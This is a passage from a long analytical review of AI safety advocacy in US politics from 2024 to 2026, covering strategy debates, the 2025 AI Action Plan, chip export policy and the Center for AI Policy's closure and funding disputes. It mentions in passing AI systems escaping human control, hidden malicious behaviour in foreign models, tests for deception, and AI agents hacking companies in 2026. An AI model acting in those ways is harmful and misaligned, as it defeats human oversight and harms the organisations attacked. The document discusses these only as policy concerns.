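In a commentary from around June, LawAI (2025) also defended state laws, though against other critics. It argued that leaving AI safety entirely to federal law would produce worse rules. New York's RAISE bill, like SB 1047, applied only to companies whose training budgets very few start-ups could match. Laws written this way are less likely to produce the horror stories Leicht feared, although the broad bills he had in mind still might.

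Leicht did not say what would prove his warnings wrong, but his argument implies some tests.

| If advocates… | Leicht expected… | It would count against him if… |
|---|---|---|
| rename safety as security and keep the same demands | officials to recognise the old agenda and reject it | Republicans accepted the old demands under the new name |
| win state AI laws | little effect on the most advanced AI, and bad examples for opponents to use later | frontier developers changed their practices and Congress copied the laws |
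| form alliances over jobs or data centres | opponents to hold advocates responsible for their allies' causes | the alliances won over Republicans without costing advocates credibility |

### Build institutions first, or prepare for the next opportunity

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) had already described what advocates should have done with the opportunity ChatGPT gave them. The essay appeared on Tech Policy Press on 3 December, between Trump's election and his inauguration. Leicht argued that advocates had tried to pass binding rules too early, when most of the dangers the rules addressed did not yet exist.

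Advocates had lost credibility. To justify strict rules, they had to describe dangers vividly, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and press reports. Some officials came away thinking that AI-assisted pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current models added little risk, those officials trusted the advocates less. Rules against future dangers are also unpopular because companies have to pay for them immediately, while nobody's life noticeably improves.

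Coalitions also caused problems. In Europe, safety advocates wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but they ended up defending the whole law, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill's supporters as merely protecting their jobs. The bill's critics kept opposing it even after Wiener made concessions, and Leicht expected them to be quicker and better organised next time.

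Leicht would have used the opening to build, fund and legally secure government bodies such as the AI safety institutes. These bodies drew less opposition than regulation did, and they could develop expertise that officials would trust when the dangers became clearer. Events in the following months partly support him, since the American testing institute outlasted the reporting duty. But the legal protection he wanted for it would have required an act of Congress.

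Leicht admitted that his argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that danger will increase fairly smoothly, so that politicians get some warning before a catastrophe. The second is that 2023 was not the only chance to pass strong rules, since advocates who believed it was should have pushed harder. In his February essay, two months later, he warned that the first accident might be a catastrophe, which makes waiting for clearer dangers look riskier. His first essay on the veto also seems to weaken the case for waiting. In it he declined to call the strategy behind SB 1047 mistaken, and suggested that the bill had come at the easiest possible moment, before its opponents had organised. He was more certain that the old methods had failed than he was about when advocates should have acted.

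Whittlestone spent less time on past mistakes. Her essay for the news site Transformer, which she wrote after the Paris summit, recommends three kinds of work at the same time:

- raise political interest, either by informing officials or by informing the public, who can put pressure on them;
- treat the current level of interest as fixed, and find policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals that officials already have;
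- prepare plans for the moment when interest returns, perhaps after a stunning new capability or a serious failure.

She gave three examples of the second kind. Governments could support AI for vaccine development, which would help against AI-designed pathogens and also appeal to politicians who want growth. They could improve their ability to monitor what AI can do, which is useful for both innovation and national security. They could also prepare for crises such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids or other infrastructure.

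Whittlestone insisted that such policies must genuinely serve both purposes, and she rejected slipping in safety measures under a false pretext. This is close to Leicht's warning about renaming. Both also wanted strong testing bodies inside government. Whittlestone thought it reasonable to assume that some important people would care more if they knew more, though she accepted that this has limits. But Leicht thought politicians largely no longer wanted such information.

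They also differed in emphasis about a future crisis. Leicht thought waiting for a disaster was a poor strategy, because it might never come or might be too large to recover from. Whittlestone favored writing plans for one anyway, alongside the other work. Preparing takes little effort and does not commit anyone to waiting, so his objection does not rule out her advice. Her approach would still fail if the first accident were the catastrophe itself.

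### Whether advocates should persuade governments at all

Leicht and Whittlestone assumed that advocates needed more influence over governments. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), published in the magazine Palladium on 31 January, argued that such influence would backfire. Landau-Taylor thought the movement was good at gaining power but bad at predicting what people would do once it had convinced them. If the American government came to believe that AI would decide humanity's future, he wrote, it would develop AI for the military, as it had done with other powerful technologies over the past century.

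His evidence came from the industry's history. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, met one of its founders at an event run by MIRI under its former name. Yudkowsky's arguments partly inspired OpenAI's founders, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to the company, then a nonprofit. Landau-Taylor said that in 2013 he had asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether warning people about powerful AI might encourage them to build it. He recalled that both called this plausible and neither argued that the benefits of the warnings would outweigh the risk.

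He also questioned the value of delay. He thought American institutions were getting worse, so the government might handle superintelligence less well in 2032 than in 2027. He preferred improving institutions in general, for example by recruiting officials who understand the fields they regulate.

Readers discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong objected that it was wrong about the purpose of delay. They said most people who want more time want it for alignment research, and research results accumulate even when governments get worse. Another reader thought it confused policy organisations with campaigns for a pause. Many of the policy organisations wanted companies to be more open and governments to spend more on safety research, which could be useful at any speed of development. A third argued that governments could increase safety spending many times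 over, whereas spending on more capable AI was already so large that it had less room to grow.

His point about the military was harder to answer, and several readers said that they or others in the movement had long had the same worry. But the first weeks of the Trump administration only partly fit his forecast. Eleven days after the essay appeared, Vance promised American dominance in AI while dismissing the advocates' warnings. The administration already wanted to speed up AI for its own reasons, not because anyone had persuaded it of the danger.

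### A more varied field or a mass movement

Leicht published his positive proposal, "Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch", on 24 February 2025 as the second part of his series. He argued that a field with more varied institutions and ideas could take more chances and would be less vulnerable. In "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement", published in September, two weeks before MIRI's book came out, he gave an example of what might work. Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, had made progress by campaigning for laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could speak for workers or for artists worried about copyright. Each would represent people with a direct interest in its subject, and a mistake by one would do less harm to the rest. Leicht had earlier warned against alliances over jobs, but he could recommend work on jobs here because he wanted separate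 groups to do it, so that safety organisations would not have to answer for them.

He opposed a single mass movement for several reasons. Most people who dislike AI are not mainly worried about extinction, so a movement large enough to matter would probably come to focus on jobs, the environment or distrust of technology companies. Safety policy also has to change as the technology changes, and people who have marched for one demand will not easily switch to another. If activists had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, their demand would already have been unworkable. Officials might also stop believing that public concern was genuine if they learned that safety funders had paid to organise it.

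In February, Leicht wrote that the movement lacked lasting public support and that its experts no longer seemed neutral. By September he was more optimistic, and called authentic public support and the credibility of its experts the two things it had in its favour. His emphasis changed partly because a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws was defeated that summer. He credited the defeat to popular opposition that senators believed was real.

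Others thought that advocates had hardly tried to reach the public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticised the community for producing many papers but few clear explanations for ordinary readers. It argued that a movement was still practical. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gave more support to Leicht's doubts. It reported little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence.

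The variety that Leicht wanted was slow to appear among Washington's policy groups. In *The Flood* (2026), he complained that prominent safety organisations had forcefully rejected a draft federal law that offered real safety gains in exchange for preemption. He thought the trade-off was difficult enough that a safety coalition should have been divided over it.

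## Approaches to the second Trump administration in 2025

Many Washington groups began adapting to a Republican government within weeks of the election, and a few had prepared beforehand. Trump soon ordered his officials to write an AI action plan, and the White House invited public comment, which gave these groups an opportunity to influence the plan.

### Advice for a Republican government

Soon after the election, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take the largest AI risks seriously. In the essay, *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he complained that Biden's officials treated every policy as a chance to advance all their other goals. His main example was NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that companies consult environmental groups, civil society organisations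 and many others about equity, the planet and other concerns before they release or use an AI system. Ball thought this approach made focused technical work impossible and had led many Republicans to see AI safety as a progressive cause.

Ball proposed a much narrower programme. He wrote that catastrophic risk was still mostly theoretical, so the government should treat it as a scientific problem. It could hire good technical staff to study and test for major risks alongside the frontier developers, and it could act on those risks if necessary. Ball noted that voters were worried about AI, that Trump had also expressed concerns, and that Trump was close to Elon Musk. These facts showed only that Trump had probably heard the arguments. Ball called the programme an opportunity but did not predict that the government would adopt it, and he said advocates would probably have to compromise to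 get it.

Some effective altruists gave similar advice that winter, recommending policies that served both AI safety and the administration's interest in national security, competition with China and economic strength. Closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, for example, would reduce smuggling to China and give officials more capacity to oversee AI. They thought better security at AI companies also had a good chance of being adopted, but expected Trump to reject any treaty that mainly restricted American developers. By early 2025 some of them believed AGI might arrive during his term. They urged advocates to get to know people in the administration but warned them not to alienate the left, since Democrats might well retake the House in 2026.

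The movement had few people suited to this work. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had been pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers for months before the election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published that November, its staff reported that over 98 per cent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they surveyed did not call themselves conservative. One reader replied that Republicans would welcome safety techniques that made AI more capable, but that policymakers also needed to hear some inconvenient truths.

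### Security language and conservative messengers

Wording was the easiest thing for advocates to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) put its proposals on catastrophic risk under the heading of national security and wrote about terrorists and hostile regimes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, began by warning that China was catching up with American AI. Both groups had reason to worry about the dangers they described, and neither had to abandon its concerns to change its wording.

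In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by urging Trump to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI or a rival authority, and under that heading requests a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. FLI also wanted the White House Faith Office to help lead a council of religious representatives on AI. It labelled the most dangerous models "RESTRICT", an acronym built from words about exports and risk.

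FLI had also changed who made its case. Jason Van Beek, the chief government affairs officer who wrote its submission, had worked for 20 years for John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. Other groups had representatives with conservative or national security credentials from the start. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, led the new Alliance for Secure AI, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, represented the AI Policy Network.

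Some advocates also went to conservative gatherings. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that people in AI safety mostly leaned left and were ignoring potential allies while Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress. He told conservatives that superintelligence would threaten the dignity of work through mass unemployment and threaten marriage through artificial companions. A reader asked what such an alliance would agree on. The reader thought conservatives who disliked the technology might support protection for workers, but probably not technical safety research.

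### What advocates requested and what the plan contained

The request for comments in the Federal Register (2025) set a deadline of 15 March and described a plan that would strengthen American "AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens. On LessWrong, *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* encouraged readers to respond and explained the rules, including a 15-page limit. The White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 comments.

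Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made 26 recommendations, many about medicine, energy, training and government hiring. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) concentrated on security, chip exports and testing. It said the government could restructure, move or replace the AI Safety Institute as long as somebody did its work. FLI asked for the most, including several binding rules.

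The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also has a section on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and control (methods for keeping AI systems within limits people set). Another section covers national security risks from frontier models. The table compares the main safety requests with what the plan included.

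| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Give the government's AI testing body a national security role | ARI, IAPS | Yes. CAISI leads tests of frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks |
| Fund research on secure and reliable AI | IAPS | Yes. A programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA |
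| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | ARI | Yes, for institutions with federal research money, with enforcement in place of voluntary promises |
| Track AI's effect on jobs | FLI | Yes. A research hub at the Labor Department |
| Use chip features that reveal location | IAPS, FLI | Partly. Agencies would "explore" the idea |
| Set security standards for model weights | IAPS | Partly. Standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use |
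| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | IAPS | No |
| Keep or revise Biden's "diffusion rule" on chip exports | ARI, IAPS | No. The administration had already scrapped the rule |
| Make AI contractors prove their safeguards against weapons of mass destruction | ARI | No. The plan's new condition for contractors concerned ideological bias |
| Develop tests for deception and automated AI research | IAPS | Not mentioned |
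| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | ARI, FLI | No |
| Impose a moratorium on uncontrollable AI, and require off-switches | FLI | No |
| Restrict exports of the most dangerous models, including open ones | FLI | No. The plan encouraged open release |

The administration accepted requests to spend money, do research and test models with companies' cooperation. It rejected or ignored nearly everything that would have imposed new safety duties on frontier developers. The clearest binding requirement, DNA screening, applies to research institutions. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) made independent security audits of advanced AI its first priority, but the plan does not include them.

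Many advocates, whose expectations had been very low after Vance's speech in Paris, were still relieved. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, who found the plan "cautiously promising", and Steinhauser, who was "pretty happy" with much of it. Michael Kleinman of FLI called parts of it a step in the right direction but regretted that it did not discuss loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, thought the proposals far better than the rhetoric around them. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) reported that technology companies were delighted too, and they had more reason to be, since most of the plan concerned things they wanted.

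### Whether advocates can claim the result

After the plan came out, IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* listed six areas where the plan matched priorities the institute had recommended, including chip location checks, national security testing and planning for AI incidents. This overlap does not show that the submission caused the plan to include any of these items.

Others had asked for the same things. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that mainly promotes faster innovation, proposed refocusing the AI Safety Institute on national security and running a large interpretability programme through defence agencies. It also asked for a highly secure data centre and easier export terms for chips that report their location. Its submission is at least as close to the final plan as the safety groups' submissions are. Some changes were also under way before July. Trump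 ordered a revision of the DNA screening rules in May, and Lutnick announced CAISI's new role in June.

Ball's involvement may explain the plan's safety sections better than any single submission does. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April, a month after comments closed, and left in August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He told Lawfare's podcast that the job he was offered would largely be to lead the drafting of the plan. Its safety sections closely resemble the programme he had proposed the previous November.

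In a Cognitive Revolution interview a year later, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said the plan was written for the Washington of 2025, in the hope that later readers who took AGI more seriously would find more in it. That may be why it avoids the term AGI. Advocates can fairly say that they supplied detailed proposals and defended them when few others in Washington did. But Ball had reached similar conclusions independently, and no public evidence links a specific request from a safety group to any line in the plan.

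### What CAISI kept doing

The plan made recommendations to agencies. Alongside it, Trump signed three executive orders on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that only the orders were binding on agencies. The safety items therefore depended on later decisions about money and staff. Frazier's *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that NIST had lost many employees and that House Republicans were proposing a 2.5 per cent cut to the Commerce Department. A commentary published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute called the interpretability measures modest for the size of the risk.

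CAISI nevertheless kept testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI, working with its British counterpart, had found security flaws in their systems, which the companies then fixed. Under the plan, CAISI was also to help other agencies run their own evaluations and to bring federal officials and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

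CAISI's work on foreign models grew. The plan kept Lutnick's instruction to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and added an instruction to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The evaluation was useful to an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, and it gave officials a reason to keep paying for people who knew how to test models, including American ones.

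As Transformer observed, an "evaluations ecosystem" is of little use unless companies evaluate their models, and no federal law required them to. Until 2026, the White House showed little interest in reviewing models before release.

### The trouble with chip exports

Export controls had looked like the safest common ground with Republicans, who wanted to stay ahead of China. Many advocates thought that fewer chips in China would make a dangerous race less likely or easier to manage. IAPS, ARI and the Institute for Progress supported tighter enforcement. IAPS and the Institute for Progress also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's best chips at training models but very good at running trained ones.

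The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then reversed itself in July, the same month its AI Action Plan called for strong export controls. Transformer reported that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, was using the plan's passage on chip location checks to promote his Chip Security Act, which would require them. But the responsible House committee was considering a weaker version with periodic tracking, and trade groups opposed even that. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

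Advocates were right that many Republicans in Congress shared one of their concerns. They had less success with Trump, who also wanted American companies to sell more and heard the opposite argument from Nvidia. The same month, he signed an order against state AI laws, although many of the groups that had welcomed the action plan objected.

### Whether new language costs an expert's standing

Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* had warned against much of this before the action plan came out. He thought groups whose work naturally fit Republican priorities, such as those that had long worked on competition with China, should make use of that fit. He criticized groups that had spent years making left-of-centre arguments for regulation and now called their projects "America First" simply because they were in America. He referred readers to the submissions to the plan for examples.

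Leicht expected officials to see through such changes easily, as he had in his February essay. Many organisations suddenly claim to agree with a new government, and most groups working on frontier AI had neither experience of party politics nor a trusted Republican to vouch for them. Officials who might have regarded these groups as fairly neutral experts would come to see them as rather clumsy political operators. Leicht thought losing that reputation would matter most after some shocking event, when officials would look for experts they could trust.

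The new language could also alienate Democrats, who were looking for a technology policy of their own and might reject ideas that sounded Republican. In the worst case, which Leicht thought most likely, a group would fail to influence Republicans and lose Democratic support in the attempt. He added that people who choose ideas to please one Congress tend to discard good ones that a later Congress might accept.

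Leicht conceded that every lobbyist adapts to a new government, and said some adjustment was part of the job. Miller defended the practice more fully in the discussion of *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*. He would talk to conservatives about work and marriage and to liberals about inequality, because they already care about those issues. He thought this made AI risk a concern for each group without aligning the cause with either party. This approach is honest if the speaker believes all the arguments, but it is harder to sustain when both audiences can read everything he publishes.

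The action plan partly tests Leicht's claim that reframing gains little. FLI combined the boldest reframing with its old demands, and the White House adopted few of them. Van Beek was the kind of messenger Leicht said the field lacked, so inexperience with Republicans can't easily explain the result. But officials would probably have refused a moratorium however it was worded. ARI and IAPS did better because they asked for more that the administration could accept. The content of a request seems to have mattered more than its wording, which supports Leicht's claim.

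There is less evidence that these groups lost standing because of it. Officials were attacking the "AI safety lobby" by the autumn, but they had older grievances against it, and IAPS still expected to work with the administration after the plan came out. Nobody could yet measure any damage to the groups' standing among Democrats, who were out of power.

Leicht's example of the diffusion rule shows a different kind of drawback. Biden's rule had limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. When Trump's officials scrapped it in May to allow large sales to the Middle East, they said America had to win the AI race, a phrase policy groups had been repeating for months. Nvidia's interests and the Gulf states' money probably mattered far more than what advocates had written. But "winning the race" can mean keeping chips away from rivals or selling as many as possible, and advocates who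 had adopted the slogan could not control which meaning the administration chose.

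## The Center for AI Policy's closure and the argument over funding advocacy

The groups that saw some of their requests in Trump's action plan had mostly asked for research, testing and better security. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems. It had run out of money by June 2025, a month before the plan appeared. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed funders who preferred research to lobbying, and his complaint started a public argument about how the movement spends its money.

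### The licensing bill

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), which allowed it to endorse candidates. It concentrated on Congress because a new president can revoke an executive order and the federal government can override state laws, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

Its main product was a model bill that congressional offices could adopt in whole or in part. The first version, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), would have required permits for advanced AI. The second, in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), based the permits on private audits, which Green-Lowe thought Republicans would like better than a large bureaucracy. It had four main parts:

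- Developers of frontier models would have to pass an independent audit. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a release if one did not satisfy it.
- The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- Companies and users that jointly caused a catastrophe could each be liable for all of the damage. The government could sue them, and so could groups of people who had lost at least $1 billion.
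- Officials could act immediately against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

This bill went much further than Biden's order, which had only required developers to report their test results. Green-Lowe estimated that it would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion.

CAIP did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. Green-Lowe wrote that when it mentioned a ban or a pause to congressional staff, they stared blankly and the meeting soon ended, but that discussing mandatory audits led to further invitations. That experience counts against MIRI's approach, at least for the Congress of 2024 and early 2025. It was soon outdated, since Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026.

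### What two years of lobbying produced

In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, organised 20 events and published 14 research papers, with an average of about six full-time staff. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Over two years, 406 meetings would be enough to see only about 50 people that often, and Congress has 535 members. CAIP was probably meeting a fairly small group repeatedly, which may be a sensible way to lobby but reaches fewer people than the claim suggests.

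Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including one to give a safety office more power and another to protect the financial independence of safety officials. None of the bills passed. CAIP kept the offices' names secret, as Washington lobbyists normally do, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

CAIP's endorsements are easier to verify. It backed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI chief executives a letter about their security promises that echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

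CAIP was mainly preparing for a crisis. Green-Lowe believed that advocates had wasted the alarm of spring 2023 because they had neither a finished bill nor a network in Congress, and he wanted both ready for the next opportunity. This made CAIP hard to judge by its early results. A former colleague who defended the group after it closed admitted that "we don't really know" whether it had made a difference. In July 2026, about a year after CAIP closed, AI agents hacked companies, which was the sort of warning the group had been waiting for.

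### The failings its staff conceded

Most of the original volunteers left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder whom many people in AI safety knew and trusted, left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and preferred research and forecasting.

The former colleague thought hiring too fast was probably CAIP's worst mistake. It put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left the group short of technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only part of this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which weakened their lobbying and contributed to two early departures. The colleague had at first blamed funders' dislike of advocacy for the closure, but gave more weight to CAIP's own failings after talking to people who knew the funding world.

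CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's pay for that employee took one hour. He expanded CAIP to ten staff by January 2025, at a cost of at least $1.6 million a year. Its income then fell by more than half. In May it had about $150,000 left and appealed to the public for money, but too late to avoid closing.

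### Green-Lowe's case for more advocates

*An Activist View of AI Governance* collects the seven essays in which Green-Lowe made his case in May and June 2025. He argued that the main obstacle to AI safety is companies' incentives, which more knowledge will not change. A company that releases a model early gains profit and market share but bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong. Most injured people never sue, and most who do lose or settle for a fraction of their losses. Car makers once left out seat belts for similar reasons. Only a law can change these incentives, and legislators will not pass one unless somebody drafts it and keeps pressing them.

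He ranked work by its distance from that goal. Officials who pass or enforce laws change companies' incentives directly. Advocates are one step away because they persuade the officials. People who draft bills help the advocates, people who comment on proposals help the drafters, and most academic work on AI governance is further away still. Supporting roles are worth more when there are more people to support, just as a full-time surveyor is useful to a thousand builders but two builders would benefit more from a third. Because the country had fewer than 60 advocates, he thought most governance researchers should move into advocacy or write things that advocates could use.

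This assumes that researchers already know what a good law would require. Critics of SB 1047 said that nobody yet knew how to test models reliably. CAIP's bill depended on auditors who could do this. Green-Lowe replied that almost any rule would be better than none, and that his bill created an office to update its technical thresholds. He also calculated that if a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion, far more than the bill would cost. But he gave no evidence for the 0.1 per cent. A donor to CAIP would also have to multiply the result by the chance that CAIP's lobbying would get the bill passed.

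His experience in Congress challenges Leicht's view that politicians no longer needed basic briefings. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Leicht could answer that these offices were willing to listen but had no political reason to act, which would fit the outcome of three accepted edits and no new law.

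Green-Lowe did not object to technical alignment research, and he expected companies to adopt most good safety techniques soon after someone invented them. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more critical. It argued that companies will skip safety measures that slow them down or cut their profits unless a law requires them, so technical research needs to be accompanied by lobbying.

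### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated his ratio of researchers to advocates from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in communications or government relations as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He usually rounded this down to three.

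He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and anyone who worked mainly on recruitment or fundraising. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, the 22 staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI, and 64 researchers at three British institutes. He did not publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

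The former colleague thought five to one was more realistic but did not publish a separate count. The table shows how much the ratio changes under different choices. Green-Lowe calculated the first and fourth rows, and the other rows rearrange his figures.

| Who counts as an advocate or researcher | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
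| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI and the three British institutes as researchers | 288.5 | 55.75 | 5.2 |
| Researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, half as effectively | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend a quarter of their time on advocacy, just as effectively | about 152 | about 106 | 1.4 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers spend their time, which can't be determined from their job titles. Someone at a think tank may write a report one week and explain it to a Senate committee the next. Green-Lowe thought such part-time advocacy achieved little, because people improve at lobbying by doing it every day and few researchers have the temperament for it. That is plausible, but he had no measurements. Even if the ratio of researchers to advocates were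 known accurately, the right ratio would still be unknown.

### Under 3 per cent of the money

The former colleague also estimated that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Publicly disclosed grants suggested a figure below 2 per cent, but funders do not publish every grant, and some say they may leave out political ones. Allowing for this, the colleague was 90 per cent confident that the true share lay between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone familiar with the field's finances suggested 2.5 per cent, which would be about $20 million a year, based on a guess of $800 million for all AI safety spending.

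These figures are very uncertain. The colleague thought total spending could be from $400 million to $2 billion, so combining the extremes of the two ranges gives an estimate of $4 million to $300 million for advocacy.

The estimate also covers only direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. A broader definition would include groups that try to change public opinion, many of which are 501(c)(3)s. MIRI's $3.2 million outreach budget for 2026 would alone add about a sixth to the $20 million. The 3 per cent is a share of all safety spending, including expensive technical research, but Green-Lowe counted only people who work on American governance, and about 22 per cent of them were advocates. Both figures could be right, but the smaller one makes advocacy look much more neglected within policy work than it was.

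### Why funders said no

Green-Lowe asked at least eight funders for money without success, including Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), and the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes smaller grants). He later published some of their replies.

Coefficient praised CAIP's detailed policy work but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still below its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. Longview said CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors had more promising options in AI policy than they could afford. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had almost the opposite worry to Coefficient's. He feared that CAIP was blurring the distinction between extinction risk and ordinary AI failures, and would give up clarity to gain influence.

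Funders also worried about advocacy in general, because a bad lobbying campaign could do more harm than a bad research paper, which usually just wastes money. It could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or leave a flawed law in force for decades. Green-Lowe liked Congress because it rarely repeals laws, but that would also make a mistake there hard to undo. CAIP tried to limit the partisan risk by working with offices from both parties. Its former staff member added that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so funders could not prevent polarisation by staying out.

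A weak group might also make it harder for a better one to get attention, since a staffer who has met one AI safety lobbyist may not make time for another. The former colleague thought contact with one group was more likely to make people receptive to others. Representative Bill Foster came to a CAIP event where student teams demonstrated AI risks, and later attended events held by other safety groups. This is only one case, and Foster may already have been interested.

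Some readers suspected that funders who had money in AI companies, or whose friends did, avoided groups that might slow those companies down. One reader who raised this in the discussion of Green-Lowe's appeal was not confident that it explained CAIP's troubles, and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP. Another reader warned donors against rescuing a group that every large funder had examined and rejected, since funders often know things they have good reason not to publish and critics of a small organisation usually want to stay anonymous.

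Green-Lowe thought the funders' own backgrounds biased them. He reviewed the careers of grantmakers at five large funders, counting people with some political experience as fractions of an expert. He found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political experts, though only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. He also wanted funders to publish scoring criteria, as the agencies that fund homeless shelters do. One grantmaker answered that groups would try to inflate their scores, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings.

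CAIP would have known earlier where it stood if funders had published their criteria, but the main disagreement would have remained. One donor told Green-Lowe that it tried to judge how much good a law would do and how close a group had come to getting it passed. By that method, a bill that is a tenth as likely to pass as another has to do more than ten times as much good to be the better investment. Green-Lowe believed his bill was worth it, but neither he nor the funders had reliable numbers for how much good it would do or how likely it was to pass.

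### How tax law limits the money

Most private foundations, corporate matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts holding money already set aside for charity) cannot give much, if anything, to a 501(c)(4). The former colleague estimated that this rules out about 38 per cent of American giving. A 501(c)(3) that passes too much money to lobbying groups can also lose its tax status. CAIP thought about 40 per cent of its work could qualify for charitable money and had applied to set up a sister organisation for that work, but the tax authorities had not approved the application by the time CAIP ran short of money.

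Individuals face no such ban, but they cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. From 2026, the first 0.5 per cent of income given away, here $25,000, earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35 per cent, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Each dollar of lobbying would then have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be the better choice, leaving aside state taxes and gifts of shares.

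A reader of the post said that 501(c)(3) groups doing advocacy were also short of money, with MIRI as a possible exception, even though foundations could legally fund them. If that is right, tax law does not fully explain the shortage, and many funders were avoiding advocacy itself as well as groups with a different tax status.

### What funders and donors did through 2026

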